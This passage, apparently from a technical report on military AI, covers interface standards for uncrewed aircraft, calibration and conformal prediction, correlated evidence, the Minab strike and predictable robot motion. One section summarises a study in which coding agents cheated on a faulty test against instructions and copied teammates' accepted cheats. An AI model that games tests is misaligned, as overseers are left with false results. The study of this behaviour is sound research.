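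A common interface can also add delay, which matters more for some systems than others. RAND's *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study* examines the trade-off between performance and standard interfaces. Its examples include active protection systems, which destroy incoming weapons just before they hit a vehicle. If converting a message to the standard format took 50 milliseconds, a supply truck would move about 20 centimetres, but a rocket travelling at 300 metres a second would move 15 metres.

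### Controlling aircraft from the ground under STANAG 4586

NATO had a standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft long before A-GRA. The stated purpose of *STANAG 4586* (2017) is to let NATO members share aircraft and the information the aircraft collect. A ground control station sends standard messages over a data link. A converter called the vehicle specific module turns them into commands for one type of aircraft, and the aircraft's replies back into standard messages. The standard grades how much a station can do, from receiving an aircraft's data indirectly at level 1 to full control, including launch and recovery, at level 5.

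STANAG 4586 places its main boundary between the ground station and the aircraft, while A-GRA places one between two pieces of software aboard the aircraft. When an operator at a ground station sends a route or points a camera, the specification can state fairly exactly what the aircraft should do next. Under A-GRA, the replaceable piece of software chooses the route. The more choices it makes, the less anyone can predict the aircraft's behavior from the interface.

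Allies also want to pass control of the newer aircraft between them. According to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*, a Boeing official expects US and Australian fighter pilots to be technically able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, an uncrewed jet. In NATO's terms, this would settle the technical side of interoperability. The two air forces would still have to decide who has authority over the aircraft during a handover, and their pilots would need to know how it responds to their orders.

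### Changing the mission software in flight

On 24 February 2026 a YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA prototype, took off and flew autonomously to a chosen point. There it activated Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy program, which completed a series of planned tests. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own program, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, which completed the same tests. The aircraft returned safely, according to Anduril's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

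Northrop Grumman has made a similar change on its Talon IQ test aircraft. The US Air Force overview describes a flight in which Hivemind performed patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft switched back to Northrop's Prism software.

The YFQ-44A flight is good evidence that two programs can command the same flight autonomy and that the aircraft can stay under control during the switch from one to the other. Since Anduril made both the aircraft and Lattice, only Hivemind had to work with another company's aircraft. The flight also mattered for the competition to supply the software for the first group of CCAs. In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for that group. By June it had chosen Anduril and General Atomics to build the aircraft, and *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) lists Anduril, Shield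 AI and Collins as the companies still competing to supply the software.

### Linking several companies' tools in MASH

Most learned components exchange information with software that does a different job. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a two-week experiment called MASH, which the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in May 2026. Battle managers, who assign aircraft and other forces to tasks, used AI tools to work through a simulated operation. Six industry teams and a team of Air Force programmers built the tools, and each simulation combined three tools from different industry teams in one workflow. One tool sorted incoming information and categorised possible objects of interest, another matched those objects with available forces, and the third generated courses of action.

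The Air Force Research Laboratory built an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other programs, to connect the companies' tools. According to Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiment, it let the tools exchange data, metadata and ontologies. An ontology formally describes the kinds of things a program deals with and how they relate, so the orchestrator handled the meaning of the data as well as its format.

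If each of the seven teams had to connect its tool to every other team's, they would need 21 agreements, but with a central orchestrator they need only seven. The risk is that translating between two tools' vocabularies loses a distinction. If one tool has a category for "vehicle, possibly military" and the next has only "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", somebody has to decide where the doubtful ones go. The tool that assigns forces would then receive a definite category for a vehicle that the first tool had classed as only possibly military.

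According to the Air Force's early reading of the data, battle managers worked faster in the experiment. Ohlund also regards the experiment as proof that a "plug-and-play, modular approach" works. That claim seems fair for getting different companies' tools to run together in a simulation. To show that one tool can replace another, the Air Force would need to swap a single tool, keep the rest of the workflow the same and compare the battle managers' decisions.

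### Testing whether programs are interchangeable

The Air Force's A-GRA overview says mission software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. Both could be right if the first installation takes weeks and later exchanges take hours. Military Embedded Systems reports that replacing a human-machine interface in the laboratory once took four months and now takes less than five hours. That figure covers the engineers' time, and pilots may need much longer to learn the new interface.

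The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter programmes, as saying that tests with several partners prove the service is not tied to one vendor. In those flight tests, the Air Force used Sidekick on the General Atomics aircraft and Hivemind on Anduril's. Bradley says there was too little time to fly every combination, so Shield AI had to show in simulation that Hivemind could also fly the General Atomics aircraft. Now that Lattice is in the competition, there are three programs and two aircraft, or six combinations to test.

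Even if all six worked, the programs could behave differently. Jensen acknowledges that the systems are neither the same nor completely equal. He compares the early flights to a student pilot's first lessons, such as staying in the assigned space and avoiding other aircraft. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects to learn over time how changes to mission autonomy affect the fighter pilot and the training of aircrew.

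Suppose a fighter pilot orders a CCA to move from the fighter's left side to its right within 60 seconds and to stay at least 500 metres away. Program A always crosses behind the fighter, while program B crosses 600 metres below it. Both accept the same order, send the same acknowledgement and reach the right place in time, so both pass the interface test. A pilot who has flown with program A for months has learned that the space below is empty after this order. If that pilot dives at 100 metres a second just as program B brings the CCA underneath, the fighter will reach the CCA's height in six seconds.

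*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives in October 2026. The onboard autonomy interpreted and carried them out in real time, including simulated combat tasks. This spares the pilot from steering a second aircraft, but the directives leave so much open that two programs can follow the same one in quite different ways.

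Replacing the trucks' route planner could cause similar trouble. Suppose a new planner starts to slow for people at 11 metres, where the old one did so at about 15. It still stays three metres clear of people and passes every test the old planner passed. The soldiers get used to it and stop worrying when a truck has not slowed at 15 metres. Then the detector misses a soldier, who becomes alarmed only when the truck is 11 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to use the stop control. By then the truck is 4.7 metres away, and it needs up to 8 metres to stop. With the old planner, the soldier would have reacted sooner and the truck would have had 8.7 metres to stop. The stop control no longer protects the soldier, even though the brakes, the control itself and the message format are unchanged.

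Designers can prevent some of these surprises by including in the interface requirements the behaviour that people rely on. For the trucks this might be "starts to slow for a person at least 15 metres away", and for the CCA "crosses behind the fighter unless the pilot has accepted another path". Testers could then train pilots with one program, switch them to the other in a simulator without warning, and check how often they misjudge where the aircraft will go. A large rise in misjudgements would mean that the programs are not interchangeable for those pilots, even if every message is valid.

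Requirements like these limit how much suppliers' software can differ, and the Air Force wants several suppliers partly because one may find better tactics. A specification that fixed every path would leave them little to compete over. It seems sensible to fix the behaviour that keeps people safe, such as separation and the response to a stop order or a lost link, and to let the rest vary. The pilot would then need to know which program is flying the CCA and to have practised with it. If a CCA changed programs in mid-flight beside a crewed fighter, the pilot would have to change expectations within seconds, and the February flight provides no evidence on whether pilots can do that.

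## Passing on uncertainty and combining several models

Suppose the detector labels the kneeling soldier "vegetation" with 97 per cent confidence. The route planner can use that number well only if its engineers know how often labels marked 97 per cent are right.

### What a confidence value means

A component is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives a hundred labels at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 of them are correct. To check this, testers sort the labels into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of labels in it:

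ECE = sum over all bins of (labels in bin ÷ all labels) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is how that works for 200 labels from the truck detector.

| Labels in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 90 (90%) | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 6.5 percentage points. The detector is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, but the direction of the gap does not affect the ECE.

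A detector can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If 5 per cent of roadside objects are people, a detector that gives every object a 5 per cent chance of being a person is perfectly calibrated but does not help the planner distinguish people from other objects. A low overall ECE can also hide dangerous overconfidence in one condition. The truck detector mislabels 1 per cent of objects overall, but 10.5 per cent in dust. If it gave every label 99 per cent confidence, its overall ECE would be zero, but only 89.5 per cent of its labels in dust would be right. A contract should therefore set an ECE limit for each condition and each important label, and specify the bins used to calculate ECE, because different bins give different results.

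### Why confidence goes wrong in new conditions

A typical neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each of its labels and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the labels are person, vehicle, rock and vegetation, those four percentages still add up to 100 when the object is unlike anything in the training pictures. The conversion does not measure how unfamiliar the picture is, so a strange object can receive a very high percentage for one label.

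Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were often overconfident even on ordinary test pictures. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew, including for methods that had done well on ordinary data.

Accuracy can fall sharply in bad conditions. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, for Maven, a Palantir system that the US military uses to analyse imagery and plan strikes. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The current software may do much better. But if a system with those results had reported 60 per cent confidence everywhere,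 that figure would have been more than double its actual accuracy in bad weather.

A detector's confidence scores can also become wrong when people become more or less common, even if the pictures look the same as before. On an open road where one object in 20 is a person, the odds that an object is a person start at 1 to 19. If the detector gives a blurred shape a 50 per cent chance of being a person, or odds of 1 to 1, the picture has multiplied the odds by 19. In a village where half the objects are people, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the same picture should raise them to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. The detector will still output 50 per cent unless somebody adjusts it.

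Recalibration corrects the percentages without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, a simple and common method, engineers divide every raw score by the same number, called the temperature, before converting the scores to percentages. If the score for "vegetation" is 4 points above the score for "person" and the other labels are negligible, vegetation gets 98.2 per cent. A temperature of 2 halves the difference to 2 points and lowers the confidence to 88.1 per cent. The soldier's label is still wrong, because temperature scaling never changes which label comes first. But a planner that treats anything below 90 per cent as a possible person would now slow down.

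Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training, so the method assumes that those examples resemble what the trucks will meet. A temperature fitted mostly to clear-air pictures may be badly wrong in dust. The engineers could fit a second temperature for dust and use the visibility sensors to switch between the two, but they would need labelled pictures taken in dust, and they cannot do this for conditions they have not anticipated.

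### Abstention and conformal prediction

A detector can also abstain by outputting "unknown" when its confidence is below a threshold. In the example of 200 labels, the detector is right 79 per cent of the time. If it abstains on the lowest-confidence bin, it is right on 82.5 per cent of the remaining 160. If it abstains on the lowest two bins, it is right on 90 per cent of the remaining 100 but leaves half the objects unlabelled.

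Abstention works only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones, though the percentages need not be calibrated. It does not protect a soldier whom the detector confidently labels as vegetation. The next machine also needs a rule for handling unknown labels. The convoy's planner treats anything labelled unknown as a person, which is safe for the soldiers but could slow the trucks severely in dust.

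Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, built so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. For the truck detector, engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 labelled objects that played no part in training. For each, they record how much confidence the detector failed to give the true label. If a person got 20 per cent for "person", the shortfall is 80 points.
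2. They sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because 90 per cent of 99 plus 1 is 90. Say it is 85 points.
3. For each new object, the detector outputs every label with a shortfall of 85 points or less, which means every label with at least 15 per cent confidence.

If the model scores the kneeling soldier as 70 per cent vegetation, 20 per cent person and 10 per cent rock, the set is "vegetation or person", and the planner can leave the soldier as much space as it would leave any person. If the model scores the soldier as 98 per cent vegetation, the set contains only vegetation.

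The 90 per cent guarantee requires the old and new objects to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same process and could have turned up in any order. If they are, the guarantee holds even when the detector is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. The assumption fails when a convoy drives from farmland into a burning town, or when engineers count a thousand video frames of one soldier as a thousand separate examples.

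The guarantee is also an average over all objects, so the set could contain the true label for nearly every bush but omit it for many people. Engineers can set a separate threshold for people, but strict targets require a lot of data. To guarantee that the set will include "person" for 99.9 per cent of people without including it every time, they need at least 999 separate examples of people in the conditions the convoy will face.

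### Counting the same evidence twice

Designers often add a second detector in the hope of greater certainty. Suppose a road is as likely to be blocked as clear, so the odds of a blockage are 1 to 1. A camera on the leading truck gives the output "road blocked", which is nine times as likely on a blocked road as on a clear one. This raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. A drone with an equally good detector then gives the same output. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the odds multiply by nine again, to 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. If the drone's software merely repeats the truck's message, the probability stays at 90 per cent. A planner that treats the repeat as independent evidence puts the chance of a clear road at 1.2 per cent when it is 10 per cent.

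Most real pairs fall between these cases. Testers can find out where by running both detectors on the same scenes. Suppose each gives a false alarm on 100 of 1,000 clear roads. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 false alarms. If they share 50, and both detect the same 850 of 1,000 blocked roads, then they are only 17 times as likely to both report a blocked road when the road is blocked as when it is clear (850 ÷ 50). If the road was equally likely to be blocked or clear beforehand, the two reports raise the probability that it is blocked to 94.4 per cent.

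Software that combines two detectors can also count the same background assumption twice. If only one road in ten is blocked, the odds that a given road is blocked start at 1 to 9. Each detector's evidence multiplies those odds by nine, so each detector alone gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. Two independent detectors together should give 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Software that averages the two confidence values gets 50 per cent, and so does software that multiplies the two final odds. To combine the values correctly, an engineer needs to know the starting odds behind each one, so the interface document should include them.

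Records help reveal dependence between reports or between models before it does harm. If every message identifies the original observation, a planner that receives "road blocked" from three trucks can determine whether three cameras saw the obstacle or two trucks passed on the first one's message. Training records can show whether two companies' detectors learned from the same public pictures, started from the same pretrained model or used labels from the same contractor, each of which makes shared errors more likely.

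These records can show that two models are connected, but finding no connection does not prove that the models are independent. Two detectors that share no training images may both have been trained only on summer scenes and fail together in snow. When nobody knows how far two sources overlap, the simplest rule is to count them as one. This avoids false certainty but is not always safe, because a planner that discounts a genuine second warning may let the vehicle drive on.

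### Two allied models that disagree

When models disagree, a commander at least knows that something needs explaining, whereas their agreement can mislead. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports that Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a case of disagreement at a conference in 2026. Two allies each have a model trained on national imagery with that country's labelling conventions and priorities, and they send a NATO commander contradictory reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence.

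Lynch wants agreed standards for how nations train and document their models, how they attribute products made with AI, and what confidence is high enough to use in a given context. For example, country A's model might classify a bridge as intact with 90 per cent confidence, while country B's classifies it as damaged with 80 per cent. Shared documentation might show that B's labellers counted any visible crater as damage, while A's counted a bridge as intact if vehicles could cross it. Both classifications would then be correct, and the commander could send trucks across.

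If the two countries mean the same thing by "damaged", the commander could combine the reports. Suppose the starting odds are even, the models' errors are independent and both models are well calibrated. A's report then makes the odds of damage 1 to 9, and B's multiplies them by 4, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent. But each country probably measured its calibration on its own pictures, so A's 90 and B's 80 may not be on the same scale. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that no master set of test data exists for measuring how well AI performs in general. For a narrow task such as judging bridges, the allies could run both models on a common set of pictures with known answers. They would learn how the scales compare and which errors the models share, without handing over classified training data.

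A single confidence threshold could make the problem worse. If NATO allowed commanders to use only reports above 85 per cent, this commander would see A's report but not B's. The right threshold also depends on the decision. A 31 per cent chance of damage is high enough to justify sending a drone to look at the bridge, and too high to send a loaded truck over it. Nations can agree in advance on thresholds for common decisions, but somebody still has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

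Lynch argues that the path to an allied advantage in intelligence "runs primarily through governance", more than through extra capability. This is convincing for labelling conventions and attribution, which only agreement can fix, but less so when two countries' models genuinely disagree in terrain where neither has been tested. Even with complete documentation, the commander could not tell which model to believe. CSIS adds that NATO has no means of enforcing AI standards, so the commander may get full documentation from one ally and none from the other.

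### The age of the data

The bridge reports might also differ because the pictures were taken at different times. If A's picture dates from Monday, B's from Thursday and the bridge came under fire on Wednesday, both models were right about what their pictures showed. A confidence value applies to the time the picture was taken, so anyone who uses it later also has to allow for changes since then.

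How much to allow for the age of information depends on the object. A truck's position can be out of date in half a second, while a building may keep the same use for decades. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3 per cent of military buildings pass to civilian use each year. If a model was 99 per cent sure seven years ago that a building was military, its result would now justify only about 80 per cent confidence (0.99 × 0.97⁷). The allowance should be based on the age of the picture, which may be years old even if the record carries a recent date because somebody reviewed it last month.

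On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ.

Press accounts largely agree that outdated intelligence was a main cause. US records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The same article cites a New York Times report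 that the imagery was seven years old. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. If those reviews relied on the same old imagery, they added no new evidence.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

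The accounts disagree more about AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists and argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some US Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the officials described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance.

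AI's part in the strike has not been officially established. Central Command received an initial version of the investigators' report in April, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. The claims about over-reliance therefore rest on unnamed officials.

The competing accounts may be compatible. A system that takes its list of sites from an outdated database can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target. Anyone who then took the recommendation as confirming the database would be counting the same old record twice, but no public account establishes that anyone at Central Command did this.

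Designers can deal with old data before the official findings come out. They can attach the date of the newest supporting image to every recommendation, and if that image is older than a set limit, keep the site off the list until someone compares it with a current one. This rule would slow the work, and commanders could still waive it, but a named person would have to do so for each site. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second model can help verify intelligence if it examines new images or public maps, but if it reads the same database, it will probably confirm the same mistake.

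### Agents that copy one another

Shared data can lead two models to make the same error. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, can also make the same error because one reads another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could fail that test or report it, but the only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade.

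Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. To separate the effect of approval from the effect of seeing the method, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

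Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start it, and within three further rounds the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12 per cent.

The effect did not always occur. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to military staff work. They also do not apply to the truck detector, which receives only pictures from its own cameras.

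If ten language-model agents share a workspace in a planning tool and recommend the same route after reading the first one's answer, their agreement may be worth little more than a single opinion. Training records would not show that the agents had read that answer, so the system also has to log what information each agent could see when it answered. Designers can preserve some independence by having each agent submit its answer before it sees the others'. They can also remove rejected work from the shared record, since a "rejected" label did not stop agents from copying it. Both measures give up some of the benefit of agents building on one another's results, so they make most sense where a commander will treat the agents' agreement as evidence.

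## Making behaviour predictable to operators and co-workers

The route planner can act on a confidence value of 97 per cent, but a soldier beside the road cannot see that value and has to judge the truck by its behaviour. The operator watching four trucks has a screen, but also needs to know which truck is likely to cause a problem next.

### Reliability, repeatability and predictability

Reliability is how often a component does its job without failing. A component is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output. Predictability is how well a particular person or system can anticipate what the component will do in a given situation.

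A frozen detector can give the same label every time it processes the same picture. This repeatability helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it does little to help soldiers predict the detector's behaviour, because cameras on a moving truck never take exactly the same picture twice.

A more reliable machine can also be less predictable. Suppose truck A stops for people in 995 of 1,000 encounters, but starts to brake anywhere between 30 and 10 metres away. Truck B stops in only 990, but it always starts to brake at 15 metres, and all ten of its failures involve people carrying stretchers. Truck A is more reliable, but truck B is easier to work around, because stretcher-bearers can keep off the road and anyone else who sees no braking at 15 metres knows at once that something is wrong. If truck A's braking points are spread evenly, a soldier who uses the stop control whenever it has not slowed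 by 15 metres will halt it needlessly in about a quarter of encounters. A soldier who waits until 10 metres will be too late, because reacting and braking together take up to 14.3 metres.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome. Its example is an anti-personnel mine. The mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, and anyone can learn that rule, but the people who lay the mine do not know who will step on it or when. Similarly, users of some weapons that circle in the air and dive at radars know which radar signal sets them off, but not which radar they will hit or whether civilians will be near it. Machine learning can take away narrow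 predictability as well, because users may not know the rule either.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability. An AI system should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so for intelligible reasons, but it can be one without the other. Soldiers can predict truck B's braking without knowing how its detector works. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the study's finding that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. The same truck may be predictable to an operator who has worked with it for a month but not to a soldier who joined the convoy this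 morning.

A contract requirement that "the system shall be predictable" cannot be tested. A better requirement specifies the person, the situation and the moment: "After the standard briefing, nine out of ten soldiers who watch a truck approach can say correctly, when it is 20 metres away, whether it will slow down." Testers could pause a video at that point and ask soldiers whether the truck will slow down. They would need to include plenty of clips in which it does not, because if it slowed in 99 of 100 clips, a soldier could score 99 per cent by always answering "yes".

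Such tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to film. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for US test teams, warns that the performance of black-box components is unknown in untested scenarios. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) goes further, arguing that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in some ways that nobody can anticipate. If that is right, designers cannot make a learned component fully predictable, so they have to choose which parts of its behaviour people most need to anticipate.

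### Failures that follow a simple rule

Designers can start by making a model's errors predictable. An error boundary separates the inputs that a model gets right from those that it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, examines how the shape of this boundary affects the people who use the model. Participants worked on a simulated production line, where an AI adviser recommended whether to treat each object as defective. They could accept the recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and over many rounds they could learn when the adviser tended to be wrong. The researchers varied how many of the object's features were needed to describe the adviser's errors, and how consistently the errors followed that description. At equal accuracy, people did better with an adviser whose errors followed a simple, consistent rule.

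Operators can catch more of a detector's errors when they can predict where those errors will occur. Suppose two detectors each mislabel 50 of 1,000 objects, and the operator has time to check 100 labels. The first detector mislabels all 50 people who are kneeling or lying down, and nothing else. If the operator knows this and there are 100 low objects near the lane, including those people, checking those objects catches all 50 errors. The second detector's errors have no pattern that anyone can state, so checking 100 labels at random catches about five.

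The rule also has to be consistent, because a rule that is mostly right could do some harm. If only 30 of the first detector's 50 errors involved low objects, the same checks would catch those 30, and an operator who believed the rule would have no reason to look for the other 20.

Designers cannot usually choose where a neural network fails, but they can add a simple rule that makes the system's behaviour more predictable. The truck detector, for example, makes errors far more often in dust than in clear air. If the planner treats every object in dust as a person, the trucks will slow down for nine or ten objects to avoid each error. This loses a lot of time, but everyone can learn that the trucks move slowly in dust. Without the rule, the detector would be wrong about one object in ten in dust, with no warning of which one.

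Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* also notes that greater individual accuracy may not produce better teamwork. Bansal's experiment is good evidence for one reason, but its task was much easier than operating in a convoy. Participants quickly found out whether a recommendation was right, and they could see the features that mattered. An operator may never learn that a distant "rock" was a person. Engineers might also find a boundary that is simple for them, such as low contrast in the infrared picture, but useless to a soldier who cannot see infrared. The boundary needs to use conditions that the people who depend on it can observe.

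A simple boundary can also be unfair to the people on the wrong side of it. A detector that misses everyone who kneels puts medics, and anyone who stops to tie a boot, at greater risk. The rule helps only if those people can avoid kneeling or have some other protection, such as the horn that sounds whatever label the detector assigns.

### Motion that shows where a vehicle is going

A co-worker without a screen learns most from how the machine moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference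 to handwriting. Friends would expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, but a note written for someone else needs clearer letters.

The two properties conflict when several goals lie in roughly the same direction. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves as expected, but for the first half of the movement an observer cannot tell which cup it will take. If the arm bends away from the other cup, the observer can tell sooner, but the path looks odd to someone who already knew the goal.

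Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so an observer judges each goal by how well it would explain the path so far. With a common simplification that considers only the cheapest way to finish the journey, their formula is:

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(ξ) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

The symbols mean the following:

- G is one of the possible goals.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the path the observer has seen, from the start S to the present position Q.
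- P(G) is the probability that the observer gave this goal before the movement began, and P(G | ξ) is the probability after seeing the path.
- C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far, such as its length.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the present position to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost from the start.
- exp(−x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x, so it shrinks as x grows.
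- ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The formula in effect measures how far out of its way the truck has gone if it is heading for a given goal. A goal that implies a long detour becomes unlikely.

Suppose a supply truck crosses open ground towards a wall 40 metres ahead. The wall has two gaps, one 10 metres to the left of the truck's starting line and one 10 metres to the right, and soldiers are resting near both. The truck is heading for the right-hand gap, but the soldiers initially think the two equally likely. A path's cost is its length in metres divided by four, a divisor invented for this example. A larger divisor would represent soldiers who expect less efficient driving.

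If the truck drives straight at the right-hand gap, it is 5 metres right of its starting line when it is halfway to the wall. It has made no detour if it is going right, and a detour of 4.4 metres if it is going left. These give exp(0) = 1 and exp(−4.4 ÷ 4) = 0.33, so the probability of "right" is 1 ÷ 1.33, or 75 per cent. The next table compares this path with two that swing wide early.

| Path | Position at halfway | Extra distance | Probability of "right" at halfway | Predictability compared with the straight path |
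|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 m right | 0 m | 75% | 100% |
| Wide | 10 m right | 1.1 m | 89% | 75% |
| Very wide | 14 m right | 3.6 m | 94% | 41% |

The last column uses Dragan and Srinivasa's score for predictability, which drops exponentially the further a path falls short of the best one. At 15 kilometres an hour, the wide path takes about 0.3 seconds longer than the straight one, but it gives soldiers by the right-hand gap good reason to move while the truck is still 20 metres, or nearly five seconds, away.

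Experiments suggest that the very wide path is not the best, although the formula scores it highest. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to a point, beyond which the path confused people and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. One likely reason is that the formula includes only the goals on its list. A soldier who sees a truck veer far to the right may think of goals that the programmer left out, such as avoiding a mine, or may decide that the steering has failed. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path may stray from the expected one. For the truck, a limit of 2 metres of extra distance would allow the wide path and rule out the very wide one.

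The starting probabilities matter at least as much as the path. If the trucks have gone left on four days out of five, the straight path raises the probability of "right" only to 43 per cent, and the wide path to 66 per cent. If a sergeant has announced over the radio that the trucks will go right, and soldiers consider this 95 per cent certain, the straight path raises that to 98 per cent. An announcement or a turn indicator is often a better tool than legible motion, which is most useful where lamps and radios are off or someone has missed the announcement.

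*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared physical task and made collaboration smoother. The experiments used novice observers and simple characters, including a simulated dot and a two-armed household robot. They support the idea that people read goals from motion, but the percentages above are not a reliable forecast of what tired soldiers will think. The cost function would have to come from trials with soldiers and real trucks, and people used to different vehicles may expect different paths.

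### Learned partners and private conventions

A planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, may learn manoeuvres that no engineer chose. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested how people get on with a partner trained this way when playing the card game Hanabi.

Hanabi players work together to stack cards in order, for a team score between 0 and 25. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own, and may communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. A player therefore has to work out why a partner gave a particular hint at a particular moment. The game suits a study of anticipation because players have few other ways to explain themselves.

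Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had each participant play one series of games with a learned agent and another with a rule-based one, without knowing which was which. The learned agent, Other-Play, was trained with a method meant to help it cooperate with partners it had never met. The rule-based agent, SmartBot, followed conventions that human players commonly use.

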